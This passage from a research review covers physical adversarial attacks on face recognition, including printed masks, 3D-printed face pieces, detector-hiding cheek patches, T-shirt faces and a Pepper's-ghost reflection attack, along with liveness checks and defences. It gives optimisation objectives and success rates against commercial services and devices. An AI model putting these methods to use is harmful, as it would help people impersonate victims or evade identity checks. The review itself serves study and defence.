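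The team tested this digitally on 500 pairs of people from CelebA-HQ, using a single surrogate.

| Hidden matcher | Target's eye region, pasted in | Adjusted without transformations | Adjusted with transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 27.4% | 31.6% | 64.2% |
| MobileFace | 48.0% | 43.8% | 63.2% |
| IRSE50 | 54.8% | 59.6% | 91.0% |
| IR152 | 41.2% | 51.2% | 91.8% |

Without the transformations, optimisation was barely better than pasting in the target's eyes, and on MobileFace it was worse. The thresholds also make all the figures look better than they should. Liu and colleagues say they accept 0.1% of strangers, but they appear to be the widely copied values that Parlayıcı and colleagues found to be much laxer.

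For commercial services, *RSTAM* reports only average confidence scores. The transformations raised the average for the same pairs from 33 to 51 out of 100 on Tencent's service and from 33 to 54 on Microsoft's. Liu and colleagues also used several surrogates with a rehearsal step like the one in Adv-Makeup, but the rehearsal step added less than 1.5 points over averaging the surrogates.

The printed test covers one attacker and one target. The team printed the mask on a portable photo printer and photographed the wearer with a phone at several positions. In the main example, five services gave scores of 64 to 85. The pattern can therefore survive printing, but one pair is too few to estimate a success rate.

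### Searching among possible faces

A depth or infrared camera can detect a flat print. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, therefore computed the shape of the attack as well as its colours. Their method, AT3D, produces a 3D-printed resin piece that the attacker sticks to the face. It looks much more like a real face to these cameras than paper does.

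Graphics software represents such a piece as a mesh, a set of points joined into triangles. The piece for the eyes and nose has 35,709 points, each with three coordinates and three colour values, so adjusting every point separately means searching over about 214,000 numbers. Yang and colleagues found that this search tends to fit the surrogate too closely. It also produces stray points and surfaces that pass through each other, which makes the piece hard to print.

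They searched instead over the coefficients of a 3D morphable model, a statistical description of how real faces differ:

S = S̄ + B_id · α + B_exp · β

T = T̄ + B_tex · τ

S and T are the positions and colours of all the points, and S̄ and T̄ are their averages over many faces. The matrices B contain typical patterns of variation in identity, expression and skin texture. The coefficients α, β and τ determine how much of each pattern to add. There are 80 coefficients for identity, 64 for expression and 80 for texture, so the search covers only 224 numbers.

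Changing one coefficient moves or recolours many points together, in ways that real faces vary. The program can't raise one point on the cheek by a millimetre just because that changes the surrogate's output. It can only make broader changes, such as a different nose, which any good matcher has to respond to. Xiao and colleagues restricted their patches to generated faces for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods digitally on 400 CelebA-HQ pairs, with ArcFace as the surrogate. The table shows each method's impersonation success on one commercial service, which they do not name.

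| Area covered | Flat pattern | Separate mesh points | Face model coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 16.25% | 28.00% | 53.75% |
| Eyes and nose | 36.25% | 75.00% | 87.00% |
| Area of a respirator | 8.75% | 32.00% | 50.25% |

Penalties that smooth the mesh did not improve transfer, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the advantage of the coefficients. On CosFace, however, the coefficient search did slightly worse than separate mesh points for the respirator and the eyes-and-nose piece.

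The program starts from the victim's coefficients and the attacker's head pose. In a test on LFW with another surrogate, this gave a success rate of 84.75% on the same service, compared with 41.5% when the program started from the attacker's own face. The search over separate mesh points reached 62.75%, so having fewer numbers to search is not enough without a good starting point.

### Printed pieces on services, phones and terminals

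The physical test used 50 pairs of attackers and victims. For each pair, the team photographed the volunteer acting as the attacker with a fixed camera in natural light, then computed and printed a piece and stuck it to the volunteer's face. On three commercial recognition services, the mean similarity to the victim rose from 9–24 to 75–84 out of 100. Four commercial liveness services, which judge an image without asking the person to move, accepted 41, 46, 48 and 48 of the 50.

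Complete devices were harder to fool. The team tested two phones with colour and depth cameras and two access-control terminals that also had infrared cameras, but did not say which result came from which device. On one device, 33 of the 50 pieces scored above the default recognition threshold, but only 23 also passed the liveness check. Enrolling victims on the other three took longer, so the team tried ten randomly chosen pairs on each. The pieces passed for six, seven and three of the ten pairs.

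The results are much stronger evidence of a working attack than high similarity scores on an online service, because the devices ran their own cameras and liveness checks. There were too few trials to rank the devices, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The tests were done in 2023 or earlier, and manufacturers may have changed the matchers and liveness checks since then.

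### Natural-looking masks and newer tests

NatMask returned to ordinary face masks but made them look more natural. According to VIPL (2025), the Chinese research group that developed it, the method reconstructs the wearer's face in 3D and uses "identity-aware style injection" to improve transfer. Users print the result on A4 paper and attach it to an ordinary mask. Attackers can use it for dodging or impersonation, and the group tested it on four public matchers and three commercial services. People rated the masked faces as more natural than images from other attacks. The group's announcement gives no success rates, so it does not show whether NatMask performs better on a moving wearer than the 2021 fabric mask.

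The main 2026 test of patterns worn by people, in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used face paint instead of masks. The patterns were less effective on the 20 participants' faces than in the paper's 3D tests. They moved the median similarities significantly towards the thresholds, but not always far enough to cause an error. Several participants reported that they could not unlock their own phones while wearing the pattern, which is informal evidence of dodging. The paper suggests that the patterns might work better in searches of very large galleries, where people are harder to tell apart.

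### Replicas of a victim's face

A realistic mask of another person is a different kind of attack, because its maker copies the victim's face as closely as possible and doesn't need a surrogate matcher or any optimisation. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) describes cheap printed nylon masks that anyone can order online and that take the shape of the wearer's face. In *UiAs* (2026), more elaborate 3D replicas fooled phones and tablets in 37% to 83% of the 30 attempts on each device.

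Whether a mask replicates the victim's face or carries a computed pattern affects which defences can work. The matcher correctly scores a replica as similar to the victim, so a more accurate matcher offers little protection and the system has to detect that the face isn't real. A computed pattern causes a matching error, so training a better matcher may help.

AT3D falls between the two, because its search starts with a 3D model of the victim's face. Part of its success may come from giving the attacker the victim's eyes and nose. In *RSTAM*'s digital tests, pasting in the target's eye region fooled IR152 in 41% of cases, compared with 92% after optimisation. Yang and colleagues compared their printed pieces only with the attackers' bare faces. Testing an unoptimised print of the victim's eyes and nose would show how many of the 23 successes on the first device depended on the computed changes.

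## Face detection, alignment and liveness checks as barriers

Most of the attacks described so far target the matcher. Before the matcher runs, a working system has to find the face, align it and, in many products, check that it is live. Each of these steps can stop a pattern that would have fooled the matcher, but attackers can target them too.

### Hiding a face from the detector

The 2016 paper on eyeglass frames includes an attack on the Viola–Jones detector, which CV Dazzle had tried to defeat by hand. The detector takes many windows from an image and passes each through a series of classifiers, starting with the simplest. It reports a face only if every classifier accepts the window, so an attacker needs to fool just one. Sharif and colleagues chose the first, which adds up the results of many small yes-or-no tests. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves all of these results the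 same, so a program searching for an attack has no gradient to follow. The team therefore replaced each abrupt switch with a smooth curve.

Researchers altered the faces in 20 digital photographs, and a face detector missed 19 of them. The changes were noticeable, averaging 16 brightness levels per pixel. When the researchers first digitally added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig or a winter hat, the detector missed all 20 faces, and the average change fell to 3 levels. Both averages are below the error of 22.9 levels that the researchers measured for printing and scanning, so printed versions might not have worked.

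Neural-network detectors later replaced Viola–Jones. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack with printed patches on one of them, MTCNN, which consists of three networks. P-Net scans progressively smaller copies of the picture through a window of 12 by 12 pixels and proposes possible faces. R-Net refines the proposals, and O-Net locates the landmarks.

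P-Net finds a face in a copy where the face has shrunk to roughly the size of the window. A patch a third as wide as the face is then only four pixels across, so fine detail has disappeared. The team computed grey patches for the three copies that mattered most, minimising

L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + α · TV + β · B

where L₁ to L₃ measure P-Net's confidence that it sees a face in each copy, TV is the total variation, and B is a penalty for black areas, which would look odd on a surgical mask. The calculation used photographs with different head positions and lighting.

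The team then filmed people at several distances, wearing the patches on a surgical mask or on bare cheeks. MTCNN missed faces much more often with the patches than without them, but the paper gives the rates only in a chart. The team had full access to the detector, and the patches did not work well for people whose photographs had not been used to compute them.

*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) describes patches meant to work on many faces. Pasting random noise or a small picture of a face onto an image had no effect on the detectors, so a patch needs a computed pattern. According to the paper, face detectors are harder to attack than other object detectors because they can find faces as small as 6 by 6 pixels.

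A later attack did not require access to the target detector. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, used three public detectors to find which parts of an image detectors generally respond to, and computed cheek patches that draw this response away from the face. The study involved 17 people. In video tests, one detector found the patched face in 3 of 575 frames at 30 centimetres, 11 of 645 at 60 centimetres and 19 of 352 at 90 centimetres. Without patches, it found the face in all 647 frames. In other tests, random patches did not hide faces.

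The detection rate rose from 0.5% to 5.4% as the wearer moved back. Ma and colleagues suggest that distance and resizing blur the patch. Smaller patches also quickly lost their effect. All three distances were under a metre, so the results are little evidence of how the patch would perform against a surveillance camera across a station hall.

### Who benefits from going undetected

Going undetected is the best outcome for someone avoiding surveillance. If the system misses a face, it has no embedding to search for and cannot match it to the wrong person. Sharif and colleagues point out that a wrong match can put blame on somebody else or alert the authorities, while a missed face may attract no attention.

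An impersonator's pattern must mislead the matcher while leaving the face detectable, because a gate that detects no face makes no comparison and stays closed. *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (2023) adds a penalty to the calculation whenever the pattern lowers the confidence of P-Net, a face detection network. The program keeps adjusting the image until it satisfies both conditions.

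The difference also affects how to read earlier results. In the corridor tests of makeup and face masks, researchers counted only frames in which the detector had found a face. That is a fair way to test a matcher, but it leaves out any frames in which the disguise prevented detection, which a dodger would count as successes.

### A second face on a shirt

A shirt printed with somebody else's face gives the detector a second face to find. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) made 100 shirts, each showing a different computer-generated person. Eight people wore them in eight poses, producing 1,608 images. Border agencies had already identified such shirts as a possible form of attack, and a wearer can hide one under a jacket until reaching the camera.

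On average, three detectors found the face on the shirt in more than 99% of images, and they usually found the wearer's real face as well. When wearers covered their faces with their hands, the average detection rate for the real face fell to 8%, but a surgical mask hardly reduced it. A system that finds two faces may take another picture or call a member of staff, so the attacker has to hide one of them.

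To test the matchers, the team cropped out the shirt faces and compared them with reference pictures at a threshold of one false match in 1,000. When the reference was the same picture that was on the shirt, ArcFace accepted 98.9% of about 1,600 images and a commercial matcher accepted 99.6%. With other pictures of the same generated person, the rates were 92.7% and 96.7%, in more than 14,000 comparisons each. These figures assume that the system selects the shirt face. The other pictures also came from an image generator, so they may have been easier to match than real photographs taken years apart.

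Checking a face's position can stop attacks that use a face printed on a T-shirt. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) used software that draws one box around each face and another around the whole person. It then measures the distance from the top of the person's box down to the top of the lowest face box. This distance is small for a real face and large for one printed on the chest.

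This check separated all the shirt images from 152 genuine images of 19 people. However, the best threshold came from the same images, which include too few genuine ones to show how often the check would stop honest travellers. The check also assumes that only one person is in view. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might manage to hold the printed face in front of their own, where its position would look right.

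### How alignment changes a pattern

The aligned crop that ArcFace receives is 112 by 112 pixels. If the same area is 448 pixels wide in the camera image, each pixel in the crop represents a block of 16 camera pixels. When the software averages each block, black and white stripes one camera pixel wide turn into plain grey.

Errors in the landmarks move the pattern. If the eyes are 35 pixels apart in the crop and the software places one of them two pixels too high, levelling the eyes rotates the face by about 3.3 degrees. A point on the forehead 40 pixels from the centre of rotation then moves by 2.3 pixels. A patch may itself cause such an error, because the software estimates the landmarks with the patch on the face.

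Shifting an image sideways by half a pixel weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. A white stripe one pixel wide on a black background has a brightness of 255, but after the shift it becomes two grey columns with a brightness of about 128. A stripe four pixels wide keeps three columns at full brightness and fades only at the edges. This helps explain why, in tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, a half-pixel shift greatly weakened a fine-grained digital attack but hardly affected a smoother one.

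Attackers include these changes in their calculations. The calculation for the 2016 eyeglass frames used random shifts of up to three pixels in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, equivalent to up to 1.5 pixels at ArcFace's resolution. AdvHat added the sticker before alignment to account for the blur. *FaceShield* (2024), a method for protecting digital photographs from deepfakes, uses two resizing methods in its attack on MTCNN so that the pattern does not depend on either one.

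Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, a study of near-infrared face recognition presented at the ESORICS security conference in 2023, separate the movement of the glasses from that of the head. Their program looks for the pattern δ that maximises

E[ L( f( t₁( x + t₂(δ) ) ) ) ]

where x is the photograph, f the matcher and L a measure of the attack's success. The transformation t₂ affects only the glasses. It shifts them by up to two pixels, rotates them by up to two degrees, changes their size by up to 2% and adds slight noise. The transformation t₁ affects the face and glasses together, and the program represents it with real photographs of the wearer in slightly different poses and at different distances.

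### What liveness checks measure

Matchers are poor at rejecting copies of a face. In most of the studies that the 2022 shirt paper reviews, matchers accepted more than 90% of printed photographs and replayed videos. More accurate matchers tended to be more vulnerable.

Some liveness checks examine texture, searching an ordinary image for signs of copying, such as the moiré patterns that appear when a camera photographs a screen. Others use depth to measure the shape of the face. Apple's Face ID, for example, estimates the shape from infrared dots it projects onto the face. Ma and colleagues' patches failed against Face ID but worked on three phones that detected faces with only an ordinary camera.

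Infrared checks work because materials look different in infrared than in visible light. Most screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a face shown on one largely disappears to a near-infrared camera. A thermal camera can show whether a surface is warm. In a challenge-response check, the person must do something a printed photograph cannot, such as blink or turn their head. A video prepared or generated to show the requested action might still pass.

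The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for liveness checks. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly flags as attacks. As with match thresholds, lowering one usually raises the other. The best liveness method in the 2022 shirt study combined depth with image features. At a setting that accepted 5% of shirt attacks (APCER), it wrongly flagged 18.5% of genuine attempts (BPCER).

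A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), covers the complete system. It is the share of impersonation attempts using one kind of attack that result in a match with the victim. Some papers report it for a matcher tested without a liveness check, in which case it measures only how often the attack produces a match.

Liveness checks often do badly on attacks they have not seen in training. The 2022 study trained two neural networks on a dataset with ten kinds of attack, including glasses, makeup and tattoos, but no shirts. When tested on the shirts, the networks had equal error rates (the error rate at the setting where both kinds of error are equally common) of between 24% and 26%. Adding depth data made one of the networks slightly worse, possibly because depth was recorded differently in the two datasets. A much simpler method, which measured how much depth varied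 across 468 points on the face, had an equal error rate of 16%.

### Why a partly covered face is different

A photograph or screen replaces the whole face, so a liveness check can find evidence of copying almost anywhere. An attacker wearing patterned glasses or a forehead sticker still has a real nose, warm skin and eyes that blink on request. A sticker also follows the curve of the forehead, so it would barely change a measure of overall depth. To catch these attacks, a liveness check has to detect a small printed area on an otherwise live face.

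The standard defines an attack as any presentation meant to interfere with the system, so patterned glasses count even though their wearer is alive. But a bank cannot reject everyone who wears glasses or has a plaster on their cheek. A strict check on coverings would raise the BPCER, the rate at which genuine presentations are misclassified as attacks, while a lenient one could let an adversarial pattern through.

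The most informative tests require one attack to pass both the liveness check and the matcher. In tests of AT3D's printed pieces on one device, the liveness check stopped ten of the 33 attacks that fooled the matcher.

Multiplying success rates from separate tests gives the combined rate only if the results are independent. If half the attacks pass the matcher and half pass the liveness check, independence would mean that a quarter pass both. But a larger patch might work better against the matcher and be easier for the liveness check to detect. The combined rate could then be well below a quarter, or even zero.

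### Patterned glasses under infrared light

Near-infrared cameras work in the dark and are less affected by changes in lighting. Cohen and Sharif tested whether face recognition that uses these cameras is also harder to attack. The matchers in their study compared near-infrared images with a gallery of ordinary photographs and chose the most similar person.

A near-infrared image has only one channel, so the glasses needed only shades of grey. When the researchers photographed a printed palette with the infrared camera, its shades fell between about 40 and 180 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the program penalised any shade outside this range. For impersonation, it also added a penalty for each other gallery member whose similarity came within 0.2 of the target's or exceeded it, which left a margin for losses in printing.

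Three people wore the glasses in a dark room lit by infrared lamps. Each tried dodging and impersonation against six matchers, with ten photographs per attempt. Dodging succeeded in 177 of 180 photographs (98%) and impersonation in 140 (78%). Impersonation success ranged from none of ten photographs to all ten, depending on the wearer and target. One matcher was trained to resist such attacks. It still failed to recognise the dodgers in 29 of 30 photographs, but impersonation succeeded in only 11 of 30, ten of them by the same person.

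Wearing glasses does not seem to explain the dodging results, because the three people also wore frames in the photographs used to measure normal accuracy. One matcher had only ten people enrolled, including these three, and was 99.85% accurate, so it must have recognised them almost every time.

The glasses worked much less well on matchers they were not designed for. When glasses designed for one of three related matchers were used against another, dodging succeeded in 23% to 63% of photographs. On a matcher with a different design, the same glasses succeeded in at most 13%.

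The study tested white-box attacks on closed-set matchers in one room, without a match threshold or a liveness check. It shows that a printed pattern can mislead a matcher that uses infrared images. An infrared liveness check might still detect the pattern, but not by checking for a missing face or a flat screen.

### The Ghost Attack

In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka described an attack that puts nothing on the face. It uses Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion from the 19th century in which an angled pane of glass reflects a hidden image while the audience sees the stage through it. In the Ghost Attack, the pane stands between the camera and the attacker and reflects another person's face from a tablet. The camera records a mixture of the two:

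I = (1 − R) · A + R · G

where A is the light from the attacker's face, G the light from the tablet and R the share that the glass reflects. The researchers estimated R at about 9%. The two faces therefore contribute about equally when the tablet is ten times as bright as the attacker's face, the strongest setting they tested. The method needs no access to the matcher and no computed pattern.

They tested it on five open matchers, using 100 identities and 8,482 video frames. The table gives, at two false match rates, the share of frames that each matcher accepted as the reflected person or as a third person who was in neither picture.

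| Matcher | Reflected person, 5% | Third person, 5% | Reflected person, 1% | Third person, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0% | 13.46% |

The paper's highest acceptance rate, 32.75% for ArcFace, consists mostly of matches with an uninvolved third person. Such a match might help an intruder who can pass as any enrolled user, but not someone holding a particular victim's passport. Both thresholds are also very lax. If 5% of comparisons between strangers produce a match, a search of about 100 people will often find one without any attack. The paper doesn't report how often unaltered images match a third person.

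Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds. At the 1% setting, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos. The attack worked better for dodging. At the 5% setting, the four matchers other than MagFace recognised every original face without the reflection, but only 56% to 62% of frames with it.

The researchers also tested three liveness models, each set to reject 1% of genuine faces. At the attack's stronger settings, the models accepted 80% to 96% of frames as live. But every attacker in the study was a photograph on a laptop screen, which a liveness check should reject even without a reflection. The models accepted 90% to 95% of these images when no reflection was added. Adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate for two models and raised it by only two percentage points for the third. The test therefore shows mainly that the models were poor at detecting screens.

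The results for morph detectors are also mixed. At a setting that wrongly flags 3% of genuine images, four detectors missed between 16% and 61% of Ghost Attack frames. For comparison, Fitzsimmons and Czajka made 100 ordinary digital morphs. Two detectors caught all of these but missed 20% and 51% of the Ghost Attack frames, which suggests that the reflection can get past a detector that works on familiar morphs. The other two missed 40% and 100% of the ordinary morphs, so they were weak even without the reflection. Hardly any Ghost Attack frames matched both people, which a morph must do to be useful in a passport.

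Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that using live participants would not have changed their main conclusions. This is plausible for the matchers, which mostly accept good photographs as readily as live faces. It is much less certain for liveness checks, because a live face has depth, moves and reflects the light in the room. The study used no commercial system and no camera that measures depth. The paper also reports each component's error rate separately, so it does not show how many frames would pass all the checks.

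## Training and detection defences, from 2018

Most liveness checks look for signs that a face is a copy, so a live person wearing patterned glasses may pass them. To counter the pattern itself, developers can train the matcher so that patterns mislead it less, or add software that finds a pattern and then rejects the picture or blanks out the area. Both approaches need testing against an attacker who knows about the defence, because he can account for it when computing the pattern. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik point out in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that more sophisticated attacks soon defeated many earlier defences.

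### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done his worst to each photograph:

minimise over θ: E[ max L( f(x + δ; θ), y ), over all δ in Δ ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for the person in it, δ for the attacker's change and Δ for the set of allowed changes. In each round, the program looks for the change that most raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph. Finding the worst case would take too long, so the most popular version, by Madry and colleagues (2018), approximates it in a series of small steps.

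Δ determines which changes the network learns to resist. In most work, it allows every pixel to change by a few brightness levels. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much this training helps matchers. For 15 ordinary matchers and nine with defences, they found the smallest change per pixel that fooled each one on pairs of LFW photographs. Under one standard attack, the median for ordinary matchers was 1.1 to 1.8 brightness levels for dodging and 0.8 to 1.4 for impersonation. Adversarial training raised both to about 10 levels or more. But the trained matchers judged only 85% to 91% of unaltered pairs correctly, compared with 98% to 99.7% for the ordinary ones.

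Simpler defences preserved more accuracy but gave less protection. Compressing the picture or reducing its number of colours kept accuracy at 99.6%, but a stronger attack could still dodge recognition with a change no larger than that needed against some undefended matchers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a matcher's architecture affects its resistance more than its training loss does, and that larger networks are more resistant. Their figures support this for dodging. Eight matchers with different architectures, all trained with the CosFace loss, ranged from 1.17 to 1.78 levels, while five with the same architecture but different losses ranged only from 1.41 to 1.78. For impersonation, the loss mattered at least as much as the architecture. Matchers ranged from 0.77 to 1.09 across architectures and from 0.92 to 1.41 across losses, and the ordinary classification loss did best. The angular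 margins in ArcFace and CosFace contribute to their accuracy but brought no comparable gain in resistance.

### Why faint noise is poor preparation for a patch

Wu and colleagues tested whether a matcher trained to withstand a change of 10 levels across the whole image also withstands a change of 200 levels in one place, which its training did not cover. They adapted the celebrity network from the 2016 attack to recognise ten people, and it correctly identified 98.94% of 470 test photographs. They then digitally added the 2016 eyeglass frames, computing the frames' pattern with full access to each network under test.

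The most resistant of the networks trained on faint noise recognised fewer than 40% of the photographs under strong attacks and fewer than 70% without any attack. Similar networks did resist the noise they were trained on, so the training had not simply failed. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 levels, one of them still recognised 74% of the photographs, while the ordinary network recognised none.

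### Rectangles placed where they hurt most

Wu and colleagues therefore changed Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker can place a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and fill it with any pattern. Glasses and stickers are rarely rectangular, but they also replace a bounded area with strong colours.

The program chooses the rectangle's position first and its pattern second, because optimising a pattern for every position would be too slow. It moves a plain grey rectangle across the picture in steps of five pixels and keeps the position with the highest loss. Then it computes a pattern for that position in 30 or 50 rounds. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels has 875 such positions in a picture of 224 by 224, and each requires a full run of the network. A faster version first calculates how sensitive the loss is to each pixel and tries only the 30 most sensitive positions,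 but it gave slightly weaker protection. The program's attack has no target identity, so the defender does not have to guess whom an attacker will impersonate.

In the paper's eyeglass tests, training on rectangles protected the network far better than training on faint noise, although no rectangle had the shape of the frames. The paper plots these results without listing the numbers, but Tong and Vorobeychik put the improvement at 80% in their later work on FaceSec.

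Wu and colleagues ran a second test with a square patch. They designed one pattern from 27 photographs to make anyone look like a chosen target, then pasted it at random positions and angles onto photographs of other people from a set of 922. The table gives the exact share of photographs that each network still recognised, by how much of the picture the patch covered.

| Network | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
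|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Trained on faint noise | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Trained on rectangles of 100 × 50 pixels | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Trained on rectangles of 70 × 70 pixels | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

Against the smallest patch, training on faint noise was worse than no defence. Training on rectangles barely reduced accuracy on clean faces, unlike the noise training in *RobFR*. However, telling ten celebrities apart is easy, and the loss might be larger for a matcher that has to compare strangers. The training rectangles covered about 10% of the picture, and accuracy fell steeply once the patch covered more than 15%.

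The attacker in the eyeglass test knew the defence, because it consists entirely of the network's weights and the attacker had access to them. All the tests were digital, but Wu and colleagues argue that this makes them harder for the defender, because printing does not degrade the pattern.

*Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) applied training against patch attacks to one-to-one face comparison. It dropped the search for the most damaging patch position and reported higher accuracy, with and without an attack, than earlier work that approximated the search.

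### Stickers and cloth masks against trained networks

FaceSec, Tong and colleagues' framework, describes an attack along four dimensions: the kind of change, what the attacker knows about the system, whether he wants to dodge recognition or impersonate someone, and whether he can compute a separate pattern for each photograph or must use one for many. It includes an eyeglass-frame attack and two attacks the team designed. The sticker attack covers both cheeks and the forehead, about 20% of the picture. The mask attack uses a grid of 16 by 8 colours, because coarse cloth cannot hold finer detail. FaceSec enlarges the grid, splits it down the middle and tilts each half to follow one side of the face.

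As with frames, an attacker using stickers or a mask gained much more from knowing a network's architecture than from knowing its training data. The table shows the range of dodging success across five closed-set systems, each tested with 100 photographs.

| What the attacker knows | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0–5% | 26–30% |
| Training data | 1–6% | 32–42% |
| Architecture | 8–92% | 54–83% |
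| Both | 94–100% | 99–100% |

An operator gains more from keeping the architecture secret than from hiding the training photographs, though many systems probably use a published architecture that an attacker could guess. The mask had only 128 colours, yet it transferred best to unknown systems. A pattern that coarse has little room for details that work against only one network.

Tong and colleagues then retrained all five systems on rectangles and attacked them again. On the network that Wu and colleagues had used, the defence still kept accuracy above 70% against frames and stickers. But mask attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained systems. The size of the mask may explain part of this, since protection faded quickly against larger patches. Size can't explain all of it, because retraining FaceNet cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but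 helped much less against the smaller frames and stickers. A good result for one network and accessory is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

None of these tests used worn accessories. Cohen and Sharif used worn glasses in their infrared tests, where the one matcher trained to resist such attacks stopped most impersonation but almost no dodging.

### Detecting the pattern

A detector leaves the matcher unchanged and separately checks whether a picture contains an attack. In their 2019 paper on generated eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues trained one for the networks they were attacking. It takes its input from the middle of the face recognition network, after the fourth pooling layer, where the picture is already a set of abstract features. They trained it on 20 photographs each of 170 people and an attacked copy of every photograph. On 20 new people, the detector caught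 every attack and raised no false alarms.

The team then gave the attacker access to the detector. They added the detector's error to the objective of the program that generated the frames, so that the frames would fool both networks. In digital tests with three photographs per person, dodging still succeeded every time, for ten people on the smaller network and 20 on the larger. Impersonation succeeded 100% of the time on the smaller network and 90% on the larger, compared with 100% and 88% without a detector. The main drawback for the attacker was that the frames looked less natural. Participants in the study of their appearance judged 43% of these designs to be real, compared with 49% of those that did not have to fool a detector.

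Wang and colleagues describe a later detector, SentiNet, which finds the region that most influenced the network's prediction, pastes it onto clean pictures and raises an alarm if it misleads the network there too. This test suits universal patterns but could miss a pattern computed for one face, which might have little effect on another. Another later detector, AmI, strengthens the parts of the network that respond to recognisable features, such as the eyes and nose, and weakens the rest. If the prediction changes, the original probably depended on something other than the face.

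### Removing it and matching what is left

Other software tries to neutralise the pattern so that the matcher still works. One early method, local gradient smoothing, blurs areas with many abrupt changes in brightness, because early patches were full of fine noise. Attackers who plan to print a pattern already make it smooth, so it may lack this noise anyway. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), which attacks both image classifiers and face matchers, reports that smoothing and another early removal method had no effect on its patches. It suggests that they failed because the patches are pieces of natural images. Patches that imitate eyebrows or somebody else's mouth might resist these methods for the same reason.

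Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, add that early removers fail against an attacker who knows how they work. They designed their own defence for faces. It trains a second network to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch, and then covers those pixels. To avoid learning only rectangles, the network trains on patches with random, blob-like outlines. Its loss gives extra weight to the edges:

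L = −(1/n) · Σ e^(β·g) · [ M · log P + (1 − M) · log(1 − P) ]

The sum runs over all n pixels. M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, P is the network's estimated probability that the pixel belongs to the patch, and β is a constant. The value g measures how abruptly M changes at that pixel, so it is zero except along the outline. Mistakes at the edge therefore raise the loss most, which matters because an inaccurate outline would leave a strip of the pattern visible.

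An attacker with a copy of this second network could compute a patch that the network fails to mark. To guard against this, the defence alters the marked area in a further step called "split and fill". Liu and colleagues report that this step substantially improves resistance to such an attacker, and that the defended matcher is more accurate on clean faces than the undefended one.

Covering an adversarial pattern helps more against impersonation than against dodging. Without the pattern, an impersonator no longer resembles the victim, and the system rejects him. But to catch a dodger, the matcher still has to recognise him from the rest of his face, so *RADAP* also trains the matcher on photographs with blob-shaped areas blanked out.

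Training of this kind helps a matcher handle missing information but does not protect it from false information. In the forehead tests by Kaznacheev and colleagues, ArcFace handled a plain rectangle well but not the computed patch. Tolerance of covered areas helps only once the software has found the patch. Zolfi and colleagues restored much of the lost recognition by digitally replacing patterned masks with plain ones, but they had not designed the pattern to withstand that countermeasure.

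*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) uses several views of the face instead of one, and interprets the scene with feedback from earlier views. Patterns often weaken as the angle changes, as the 2019 glasses did on two of the four networks. On impersonation patches of several sizes, the method did better than older patch-removal methods, including two that had trained on similar patches. Asking the person to turn their head could give a fixed camera some of the same information.

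More recent removers use diffusion models. DIFFender adds noise to a picture and has the model reconstruct it several times. The reconstructions differ most where the patch is, so the software can locate the patch and replace it. According to *IAP* (2025), a paper on patches that people cannot see, DiffPAD sharpens the picture, isolates the patch and fills the gap with generated content. A model that rebuilds part of a face may add features that the person doesn't have.

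### Guarantees

All the defences above could fail against a better attack, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the system's answer. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change such a system can withstand. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday images, their classifier was provably correct for 49% of pictures when the change had a Euclidean length below 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

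The proof for smoothed networks covers only very small changes to an image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so raising one colour value of one pixel by half its range reaches the limit. The 2016 eyeglass frames cover about 3,260 pixels with three colour values each. Changing every value by 100 levels out of 255 gives a size of about 39, or 78 times the limit. In tests by Wu and colleagues, smoothed networks recognised fewer than 20% of photographs even under fairly weak eyeglass attacks. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extends the proof to systems that compare embeddings, as face matchers do, but it covers the same kind of small change.

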